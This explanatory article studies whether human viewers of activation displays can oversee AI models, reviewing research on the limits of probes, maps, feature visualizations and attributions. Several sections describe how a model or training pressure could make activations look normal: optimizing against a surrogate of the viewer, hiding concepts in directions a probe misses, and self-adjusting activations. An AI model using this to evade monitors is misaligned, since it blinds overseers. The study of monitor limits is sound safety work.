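# Could an AI model make its internal activations look normal to human viewers?

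## What it means to oversee a model through pictures of its activations

Overseeing an AI model means checking what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Most checks look at the model's outputs, such as the text it writes or the commands it runs. Some researchers want people to monitor its activations, the many intermediate numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. People would see these numbers as images, maps, colored text or short written descriptions. Activations might reveal a problem that the outputs hide. But a model could also come to produce activations that look normal to viewers while something is wrong, and someone who trusted the display might then be worse off than someone who had none.

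### From the network to the viewer's verdict

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms the list, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the intermediate lists, called activations, to neural activity in the brain, in that they contain what the model is processing but are hard to decode. There are also too many numbers for a person to read directly. LFM3-1.7B, a small model from Liquid AI, has 24 layers and computes 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, so a page of 500 tokens produces about 25 million numbers.

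The renderer is the procedure that turns these numbers into something to look at, the display is what it produces, and the viewer is the person who looks at the display and judges whether all is well. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) describes a renderer for LFM3-1.7B. One of its prompts is "My favorite animal is the". At the final "the", a layer slightly past the middle of the network outputs 2,048 numbers. A small second network compresses them into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to one of 32 levels. Each level has a color, so the result is a 32-by-32 piece of pixel art. Furuichi and Tan trained the renderer to make this picture resemble one of 1,613 pictograms (such as a bird, a cat, or milk) whenever the activation is close to the matching concept. A viewer would then decide whether the picture belongs at that point in the text.

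An activation looks normal if the viewer cannot tell its display from those produced during ordinary, harmless operation. This depends on the renderer as much as on the model, because an activation has no appearance until someone designs one for it.

### The main kinds of display

Feature visualization, the oldest of the displays in common use, synthesizes an image that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. The method uses a gradient, which measures how fast the unit's activation changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and repeatedly adjust every pixel in the direction that makes the unit respond more strongly. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the network but means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that favor smoother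 or more natural images. The most photorealistic results come from using a learned model of real images as the constraint, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what from the constraint. An overseer should take this seriously, because the picture looks natural partly as a result of the constraint.

Activation atlases extend feature visualization from single units to a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and kept the activation from one random patch of each. They laid these activations out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to put similar data points near each other. Then they divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a feature visualization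 of each average. Across the finished atlas, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water.

OpenAI, which developed activation atlases with researchers at Google, presented them as a tool for auditing. One atlas showed that the classifier told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, and pasting noodles into the corner of a photograph fooled the classifier 45 percent of the time. As a live display, though, an atlas has serious limits, most of which Carter and colleagues list. Computing one takes minutes to hours, and the averaging can hide important features if the grid cells are the wrong size. Atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. An atlas also shows only activations like those in its sample, so the strange activation that an overseer most wants to see may have no place on it.

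A plain two-dimensional map keeps the layout but drops the pictures. Each activation becomes a dot, and the viewer looks for clusters or for a dot that sits apart. The mapping methods can distort both. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE, a popular alternative to UMAP, cannot draw one point as substantially far from all the others, whatever the data. In practice, distant outliers often end up inside a cluster. UMAP can err in the other direction. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) mapped the internal states of the language model LLaMa several times and got a different picture on each run. On some runs, a few stray points squeezed nearly everything else into a small area. In the two samples examined, these points came from punctuation and formatting, and a viewer watching for anomalies would have flagged them. *Embryology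 of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP only for patterns that also hold in the original high-dimensional data, a check that is sensible in research but hard to do while watching a live display.

Colored text starts from a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores activations by a weighted sum. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a network with three neurons. Suppose that text about cats produces, on average, the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Use those numbers as weights, and an activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.70 while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first is probably about cats. Real probes have thousands of weights, which researchers fit to labeled examples, and they usually convert the sum into a probability:

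p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, and displayed the scores as yellow highlights over a model's answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, which means that it ranked a fabricated item above a genuine one 87 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a more computationally demanding method based on the model's uncertainty. The highlighted example leaves out every score below 0.4. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used probes for harmful content to color words from white to red. They rescaled the scores within each prompt, so the highest-scoring word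 is always fully red, even if the whole prompt is harmless. Red therefore shows that a word scored higher than others in the same prompt, not that it is dangerous. Shah and colleagues warn that proper normalization and careful inspection matter.

Pixel art like Furuichi and Tan's is an early example of turning activations into images, and video would be a stream of such images. The remaining kind of display is a written description, such as one produced by a natural language autoencoder. In this method, one model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds the activation from those words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

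### The proposal to oversee by sight

The forum proposal "Visual Cortex in the Loop" makes the most explicit case for having people watch pictures of a model's activations. It starts by distinguishing slow oversight from fast oversight. In slow oversight, people spend days or weeks gathering logs, running experiments on a model's internals, holding meetings, and deciding whether to halt a deployment. In fast oversight, someone watches a system at work and decides within seconds or minutes whether to block it.

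The proposal gives people a limited role, because weak AI systems that people already trust can probably do whatever a person can do in a few minutes, including the fast watching. People could still be useful for decisions so rare and high-stakes that the cost of human labor hardly matters, and in domains where the trusted AI systems may be too easy to fool. Reading is too slow in those cases, so people would look at pictures instead, on the grounds that the visual cortex (the part of the brain that processes sight) has more bandwidth, handles more in parallel, and is better at noticing anomalies.

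A chat window could color each word according to probes, such as one for deception, with hue showing one probe's output and saturation showing another's. An image generator could show a dog when the model's activations represent a dog, and a video could show how the activations change over time, with hundreds of AI systems merged into a single stream. A swarm of colored particles could represent many agents at once. A model could also label its current activity with emoji, but it writes these itself, so they don't provide an independent view of its activations.

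The argument about format has some merit. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, print a raw dump of computer data beside a picture of a lion and remark that only the picture would warn a person in time. But people have a lifetime of practice at recognizing animals and none at reading activations. Whether their ability to spot anomalies carries over to an invented visual code has to be tested, and the proposal includes no measurements.

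Human viewers also have to compete with monitors, which are automated systems that read activations or outputs and flag problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and that informed a deployment in Google's public Gemini models. The model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. The best probes matched or beat language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and no human viewer could work nearly that cheaply. A viewer might be more robust, though, because the paper also found that its techniques did little against attackers who adapt to them. The case for human viewing therefore depends on whether a person is harder to fool than a probe.

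### How a display could come to look normal

A person with access to a model, or to its inputs, could optimize either one until the display of its activations looks harmless. If the target is an automated monitor, the optimizer can in principle follow a gradient, because the monitor is a computation. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human viewer, so the optimizer would need a surrogate, a computer model that predicts the viewer's reactions. Crude surrogates for parts of human vision exist. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a model to predict brain-scan responses to images, synthesized images to maximize the predicted response of chosen brain regions, and showed them to volunteers, whose brains responded as predicted. Predicting whether a trained viewer will call a display normal would take a much more capable surrogate,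 but the principle is the same.

Training pressure can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The term covers any influence that a monitor's or viewer's verdicts have on which model results from training. As *The Story So Far* explains, a network that training penalizes for using a concept may keep using it in a form the probe no longer detects. People can also exert this pressure without a gradient. If developers keep retraining or discarding versions of a model whose displays look odd, they will end up with a version whose display looks fine, and they won't know whether they removed the problem or only its appearance. Alain and Bengio avoided this by using probes like thermometers, to take readings without affecting the model.

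Finally, a model might adjust its own activations while it is running, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). *The Story So Far* describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers asked the model Claude to think about a topic without mentioning it, and the concept became active inside the model. Instructions can therefore change activations to some degree. To look normal on a particular display, a model would need much more than this, including some information about what the renderer picks up and what the viewer expects to see. Strict access controls and keeping verdicts out of training would not be enough to stop a model that could do it.

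### Where the check can fail

A problem can go unnoticed because the renderer leaves it out of the picture or because the viewer overlooks it. In the first case, the picture looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong, so training the viewer won't help. Furuichi and Tan measured something close to this. They took the pictures that most resembled their pictograms and changed 1 percent of the pixels, about ten out of 1,024, to random colors. Similarity to the pictogram fell only from 0.898 to 0.880, but the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, doubled from 41 to 84. With 5 percent of the pixels changed, perplexity reached 727 while similarity was still 0.813. So two pictures that a person would call the same can stand for very different computations. The visible content did have some effect, since when the researchers swapped in the picture of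 another concept, that concept's word entered the model's top ten predictions in 37 of 72 trials. But much of what the model used was in details that a viewer would take for noise.

The viewer fails when the evidence is on the screen and the person misses it or explains it away. With Obeso and colleagues' highlights, the renderer leaves a word scoring 0.39 uncolored, so the viewer has no highlight to miss, but it gives a word scoring 0.41 a pale yellow tint that a hurried reader may overlook. Viewer failures are more likely after a long stretch of normal displays, because a person who has approved a thousand harmless screens tends to approve the next one. Colored text also can't highlight anything that the underlying probe misses. The viewer can still catch it by reading the words, but the activations won't have helped.

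No known study has tested the whole process, in which a model is under some pressure to look normal, a renderer turns its activations into pictures, and people judge the result. The available evidence covers only parts of it. Mathematical results show limits on what any renderer can convey, and experiments with known activations check what particular renderers do convey. Other experiments test whether models can change their activations on request, and what happens to models trained under a monitor. Psychologists have shown people images that an optimizer had tuned to sway them. Studies of unarticulated judgment examine cases where a person judges better than chance but can't explain how, a skill that may be harder to copy into a surrogate. People have also used displays to audit working models. The record of these audits is the evidence closest to practice, but it is skewed because it includes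 only problems that somebody found.

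## What theory says a display must leave out

A display usually contains far fewer numbers than the activations behind it, so some different activations must produce the same picture, and a viewer can't tell them apart by looking at it. For simple displays, basic arithmetic shows how much is lost. Researchers have proved more specific limits for two-dimensional maps, feature visualizations and some other common methods.

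### Different activations, same picture

Suppose a layer has only three activations and a display plots the first two as a dot. The activations (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −4) both give a dot at (3, 1). A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) scores them 2 and −4, so it separates them. If only the third number tracked deception, the plot would look the same for an honest answer and a deceptive one.

The probe also misses some differences that the plot shows. It scores both (3, 1, 2) and (9, −5, 2) as 2, while the plot puts their dots far apart. If most dots fall near (3, 1), an overseer watching the plot would notice the stray dot at (9, −5), but one relying on the probe would not. Neither tool is better in general, and an overseer can catch more by using both than by using either alone.

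Mahran (2026) generalizes the argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Any observer sorts situations into groups whose members it can't tell apart, and anything it then computes or decides can depend only on the group. A viewer's verdict on a display is such a decision, so it can't differ between two activations that the renderer displays identically.

It follows that matching displays and differing displays are not equally informative. If a fixed renderer draws two activations differently, then they are different. If it draws them identically, they may or may not be. Mahran proves this for interpretability probes, and the same reasoning covers pictures. An overseer can learn from a display that something has changed, but not that nothing has. (A renderer with randomness in it, such as a UMAP map that comes out differently on each run, doesn't even guarantee the first half.)

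Mahran also proves that adding a monitor lets the overseers distinguish more only if it separates some pair that all the existing monitors merge. The plot and the probe above meet this condition, but text colored by a probe doesn't if the overseers already have the probe's scores.

Mahran also proves that if a model controls one source of evidence and the overseer checks all the sources against each other, the model can use its source to hide only what the others miss. But the proof assumes that the other sources keep giving true readings of what the model is doing. A plot and a probe that read the same layer aren't independent in this way, since a model that could alter its activations there might alter both readings at once.

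### Counting the free directions

A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations per token computes a weighted sum, w · h, of the activation vector h. If h changes to h + d, the sum changes by w · d, so the probe's score stays the same whenever w · d = 0. That is one equation in 4,096 unknowns, so the activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A linear two-dimensional plot computes two weighted sums, one for each axis, which leaves 4,094 such directions. Using the plot and the probe together leaves 4,093, provided that the probe's weights aren't a linear combination of the plot's. A thousand independent probes would still leave 3,096.

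By this count, the plot has almost no advantage over the probe. The same is true of changes that are only partly hidden. If an activation moves one unit in a random direction, its dot typically moves about 0.022 units (the square root of 2/4,096), and the score of a probe whose weights have length one typically changes by about 0.016. People can improve the plot by choosing its axes well. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions in which the data vary most, so ordinary differences between activations show up much better than differences in random directions. But an abnormal activation may differ from the rest in a direction where ordinary activations hardly vary, and PCA would leave that direction out.

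Any continuous renderer that turns more numbers into fewer, linear or not, must give some different activations the same picture, and rounding makes many more of them look identical. The pixel-art renderer for LFM3-1.7B produces 1,024 squares with 32 possible colors each, or 5,120 bits. If each of the layer's 2,048 activation values takes 16 bits, the renderer starts from 32,768 bits. Each possible picture therefore stands for an average of 2^27,648 possible activations.

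Nearly all of the activations counted above will never occur. The model's weights and inputs determine its activations, which may occupy only a small part of the available space. We can't work out from the count alone whether training could push a model into the free directions while it still does its task. It also matters how later layers use these activations. If they ignore the third number in the small example above, the model can change it freely, but this won't affect anything the model does. The model can use that number to carry information only if later layers rely on it, and then changing it to suit a display may make the model worse at its task. The dangerous directions are those that later layers use and the display omits, and nobody can count them without studying the particular model.

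Counting the omitted directions also treats all differences as equally important. Many of the 4,094 directions that a plot omits may concern punctuation, grammar or a word's position in the text, and a viewer is better off without them. A display that showed everything would be as unreadable as the raw numbers. An overseer needs every harmful activation to produce a different picture from every harmless one, and for a well-defined problem a single well-chosen direction might be enough. The count is the same for an excellent deception probe and a probe with random weights, because both leave 4,095 directions free.

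Finally, the limit applies to a single plot, not to the recorded activation. A set of 2,048 plots, each showing two different coordinates, would show every coordinate. Nobody could watch them all live, but an overseer who stores the activations can decide afterwards which directions to plot. If a model had come to look normal on one plot, there would be no particular reason to expect it to look normal on another that played no part in its training.

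### Maps that bend the data

t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear maps designed to keep neighboring points together, not to preserve every distance.

For each point, t-SNE gives every other point a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. It then divides each weight by their sum. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the map can't show the change.

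For example, suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 9 if they don't. Points in the other cluster are then three times as far away as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, so the other cluster is only about 4 percent farther away, and the clusters have almost disappeared. But t-SNE still draws the same two clearly separated clusters.

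*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* uses this property to prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Also, any two maps that t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets whose distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. An overseer who sees harmful and harmless activations in separate clusters on a t-SNE map therefore shouldn't conclude that they are well separated in the model.

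A linear plot can be better for spotting anomalies, despite the directions it omits. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with everything else, while PCA, a linear method, kept them mostly separate. But *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that under some standard models of clustered data, t-SNE places points from the same cluster noticeably closer together than points from different clusters. A t-SNE map will therefore usually show strong clusters, though some of the clusters it shows may be weak in the data.

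No mapping method can solve this problem in general, as Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They describe a dataset by which points are neighbors, and they require a map to place neighbors within some distance of each other and all other pairs farther apart. For an overwhelming fraction of possible neighbor patterns, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the method can use curved or otherwise unusual spaces and allow some overlap between neighbors and non-neighbors. In ordinary flat space with no overlap, it grows in proportion to the number of points. An earlier theorem they cite gives a minimum of one dimension for every 15 points, so a typical pattern among 100 points would need at least seven dimensions.

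The theorem may not apply to a real model because it describes typical neighbor patterns. Most possible patterns are close to random, and activations aren't. Snoeck and colleagues partly address this by showing that patterns with clear clusters also generally need more dimensions as the number of points grows. A large map of activations therefore probably has some neighbors in the wrong places, but an overseer can't use the theorem to determine whether one of them is the activation that should have raised an alarm.

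### What a picture of a unit leaves open

A feature visualization discards information differently. It shows one input that strongly activates a unit, and the viewer has to infer how the unit responds to every other input.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. Their formal definition covers the reverse case, in which two units u and v have the same visualization, m(u) = m(v), but behave differently. The reverse case is worse for an overseer, because a unit whose picture looks normal may behave abnormally. The researchers also showed the problem in practice by altering image classifiers so that units displayed arbitrary pictures while the classifiers worked almost exactly as before.

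The theorems treat a unit as a function f that takes an input, such as an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the viewer is given the exact inputs that minimize and maximize f, and the values of f at both, which is more than a real feature visualization provides. A decoder is any rule that turns these four facts into a prediction of f for every input. The theorems cover all possible decoders, so they hold no matter how skilled the viewer is.

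One decoder needs no cleverness. It always predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, and Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − prediction| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any decoder and any unit, another unit shares the same four facts, and the decoder is wrong about that other unit by at least half the range on some input.

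For example, the functions f(x) = x^10 and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10 both increase on the interval from 0 to 1. They share a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their feature visualizations are identical. But f stays close to 0 for most of the interval and rises steeply near the end, while g rises steeply at the start and then levels off. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. A viewer who predicts 0.5 there is wrong by almost half the range for both functions, and any other prediction is worse for one of them.

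Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the viewer only has to decide whether the response to a given input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions shows why the viewer fails at this too. At x = 0.5 the right answer is "minimum" for f and "maximum" for g, and the viewer can't tell from the picture which function produced it.

Geirhos and colleagues consider what a viewer might know about the unit in advance, with assumptions ranging from none to very strong. "No" in the table means that the visualization can't guarantee a correct answer.

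| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they predict its response, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network was trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| Its response changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
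| It is monotonic (it never reverses direction) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the guaranteed error might fall from half the range to a quarter, but no further. The row on weighted sums is more surprising, because these are the simplest functions that anyone would use a neural network for. Take two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and compare these units:

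0.01 + 0.99x − 0.01y

0.99 + 0.01x − 0.99y

Two functions of x and y can both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but differ at (1, 1), where the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The first depends almost entirely on x and the second almost entirely on y, but a viewer can't tell them apart from a picture of the extremes.

These worst-case results don't imply that most feature visualizations mislead. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who used feature visualizations to pick which of two photographs strongly activated a unit did better than chance. A person's guesses may happen to suit the units they are shown, but the person has no known way to check in advance whether they suit a given unit. The counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is little reason to think that ordinary training would avoid units that defeat a sensible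 viewer, but nobody knows how often it produces them.

In theory, adding real photographs to the display doesn't remove the problem. Two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still differ greatly on others, including some quite similar to those ten. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them, and they support this with their theorems and a sanity check on an ordinary network. They consider the method unreliable for outside auditors who didn't train the model.

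### Heat maps and what they seem to promise

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a line in a loan application, by its contribution to the model's output. Displays often show these scores as a heat map. People tend to take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference.

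Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither reading is safe for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

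A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1. One model computes x and another computes 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing the feature slightly from its current value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The attribution depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, while the user wants to know the effect of small changes from the current value.

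The general theorem concerns any test that uses a complete and linear attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the current input. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behavior when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability of not raising a false alarm when the model has the other one. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. For any class of models as rich as ordinary neural networks:

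specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin catches half of the cases and raises a false alarm on half of the rest, which is as good as this limit allows. A test guaranteed to catch at least 90 percent of cases can't also guarantee a false-alarm rate below 90 percent.

This theorem also describes a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks too. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether changing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing. So the problem does occur in practice, at least on these tasks.

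Attributions can also draw attention to the wrong thing. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that many popular methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model is predicting. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a background hum, and another records only the hum. A model can isolate the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. The second recording then gets a high attribution, which correctly reflects that the model uses it, but a viewer would be mistaken to infer that it contains information about what was said.

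For sufficiently small changes, however, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five randomly chosen trials detect it with a probability of at least 92 percent and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. An overseer with a specific suspicion could do that many runs, but not for every token in a live stream.

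### From pictures of a unit to live displays

The theorems about feature visualization concern a picture that someone makes once and then uses to predict responses to new inputs. A live display only has to draw the activations that the model has already computed for the current input. In the example with x^10, the two units have identical feature visualizations, but at x = 0.5 a live gauge would show 0.001 for one and 0.999 for the other. Theorems 1 and 2 don't limit a display that only plots the activations.

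Feature visualizations become relevant when the viewer wants to know what a reading means. Suppose a gauge reads 0.6 for a unit whose feature visualization shows feathers. The visualization depicts an input that drives the unit to its maximum, usually far above the activation any natural image produces, so the viewer can't rely on it to interpret a reading of 0.6. A live version of an activation atlas would have the same weakness, because the viewer would interpret each dot using a synthesized image.

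Attributions are closer to live displays because they describe one input. The impossibility theorem would apply in full to a live heat map that used SHAP or Integrated Gradients if the viewer relied on it to judge what the model would do if the input changed. The theorem doesn't apply to text colored by a linear probe, as long as the viewer reads each color only as the probe's score at that word, because the score isn't a prediction about a changed input.

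The many-to-one argument, by contrast, applies to live displays without adjustment. A display that covers several layers does give the viewer more than one chance to notice a difference. If a difference hidden at one layer eventually affects what the model writes, it must also alter activations at some later layer, where another picture might reveal it. The rebuilding step of a natural language autoencoder offers a different check. If the second model could rebuild every activation exactly, no two different activations would share a description. When the rebuilding is inexact, either the description left something out or the second model didn't make full use of it, and the size of the error doesn't show whether the missing part was important.

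## Experiments on whether displays report activations faithfully

The theorems show that a display can mislead, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to fool the viewer. To find out, researchers have compared networks' recorded activations with what the displays suggest, mostly for feature visualizations and two-dimensional maps. Both have faults that an overseer would have to allow for even if the model did nothing to disguise its activations.

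### Does the network treat the picture like a photograph?

A feature visualization of an image classifier's "cat" unit should show what the unit responds to in photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by feeding visualizations back into the network. A faithful visualization should activate many of the same units as cat photographs do on the way to the "cat" unit. If it activates different units, viewers can learn little from it about how the network recognizes cats.

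The researchers studied the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for one known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and excluded photographs the network misclassified. At each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the activations rank in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Comparing every pair of photographs at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.

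A raw correlation is hard to judge, because any two photographs have some activations in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results for each layer:

normalized similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the average correlation between a visualization and a photograph of the same class, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average for two photographs of different classes. For example, suppose that at one layer the correlation is 0.50 for two cat photographs, 0.30 for a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.32 for a cat visualization and a cat photograph. The normalized similarity is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1, which means the visualization is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than an airplane photograph is.

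The normalized similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless, since those layers respond to simple things like edges, which a good picture of a cat needn't share with a photograph. But similarity was also close to 0 in the middle layers, including some that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

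A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they look so unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original training set, ImageNet, but standard models are noticeably less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, two same-class photographs from either collection still had much more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations may be far stranger to the network than anything in NINCO. In either case, the network processes a visualization differently from the inputs it is supposed to explain, which is a problem for an overseer.

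The check covers only last-layer units in one network, with one way of making visualizations. Passing it wouldn't prove that a method is reliable, since two images can produce similar activations through different computations. But a failure is informative, and anyone proposing a new feature visualization method can run the check.

When Geirhos and colleagues made the deliberate alterations mentioned earlier, changing the pictures for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

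### What viewers learn from the pictures

A picture that the network handles strangely might still teach a person something useful. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether such pictures help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, each with a plain square over a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Viewers had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time. For instance, if the unit's pictures all showed a dog's eye, a viewer should pick the copy in which the eye was still visible.

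Fifty crowd workers took part in each version of the test. They saw nine reference images for the unit in four versions and none in the fifth. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
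| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualizations raised accuracy by only seven percentage points, and ordinary photographs helped crowd workers just as much. People did better than chance without any reference images because some squares cover dull background and others cover the main object. Picking the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63 percent of the time. An overseer told only that viewers were 67 percent accurate would give the display too much credit, because most of the improvement over guessing came from common sense about photographs.

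The viewers also often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Pairs of people who saw feature visualizations scored 0.14, compared with 0.33 for pairs who saw photographs. Two people who are each right 67 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes would score about 0.12, which is close to the score for feature visualizations. The mistakes with feature visualizations were therefore mostly unrelated, and a vote among several viewers might be more accurate than one viewer's judgment. But voting would multiply the labor, and crowd workers already took about seven seconds per decision, with each decision covering a single unit.

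Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether newer and larger models are easier to understand. They used a simpler task. Viewers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. They tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

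Viewers who saw photographs as the reference images were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for all seven models the researchers tried them on. Units were no easier to understand in larger models or in models with larger training sets, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest model in the comparison.

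These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers also tried less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the stronger photograph was at the 99th percentile of activation. With feature visualizations, it fell close to chance. The experiment supports the theoretical worry that a picture of a unit's maximum is a poor guide to a reading of 0.6. This matters for a live display because most of the activations it shows will be moderate.

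With photographs, viewers' confident answers were right more often than their unconfident ones for almost all of the models, but with feature visualizations this held for two models at most. Viewers may therefore not know when they are guessing about feature visualizations.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to predict which units people will understand from how directly the optimizer moves when it turns a photograph into a feature visualization. Across 84 units, people did somewhat better on those where the optimizer's first steps pointed in nearly the same direction (a correlation of −0.36 between accuracy and the angle of the turn). They call this result very preliminary, and the relationship disappeared when they measured the whole path. The alternative is to test people on every unit, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units.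 They released their data so that others could build automated predictors of human understanding. Such a predictor would make testing cheaper, but it would also be a step toward a surrogate for the human viewer.

### Newer models and a flaw in the test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that the two-photograph task overstates what people understand. They repeated it for two of the same models but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Viewers still scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. If those images show corn and one of the new photographs also shows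 corn, the other photograph is more likely to be correct, and the viewer can choose it without knowing what the unit detects.

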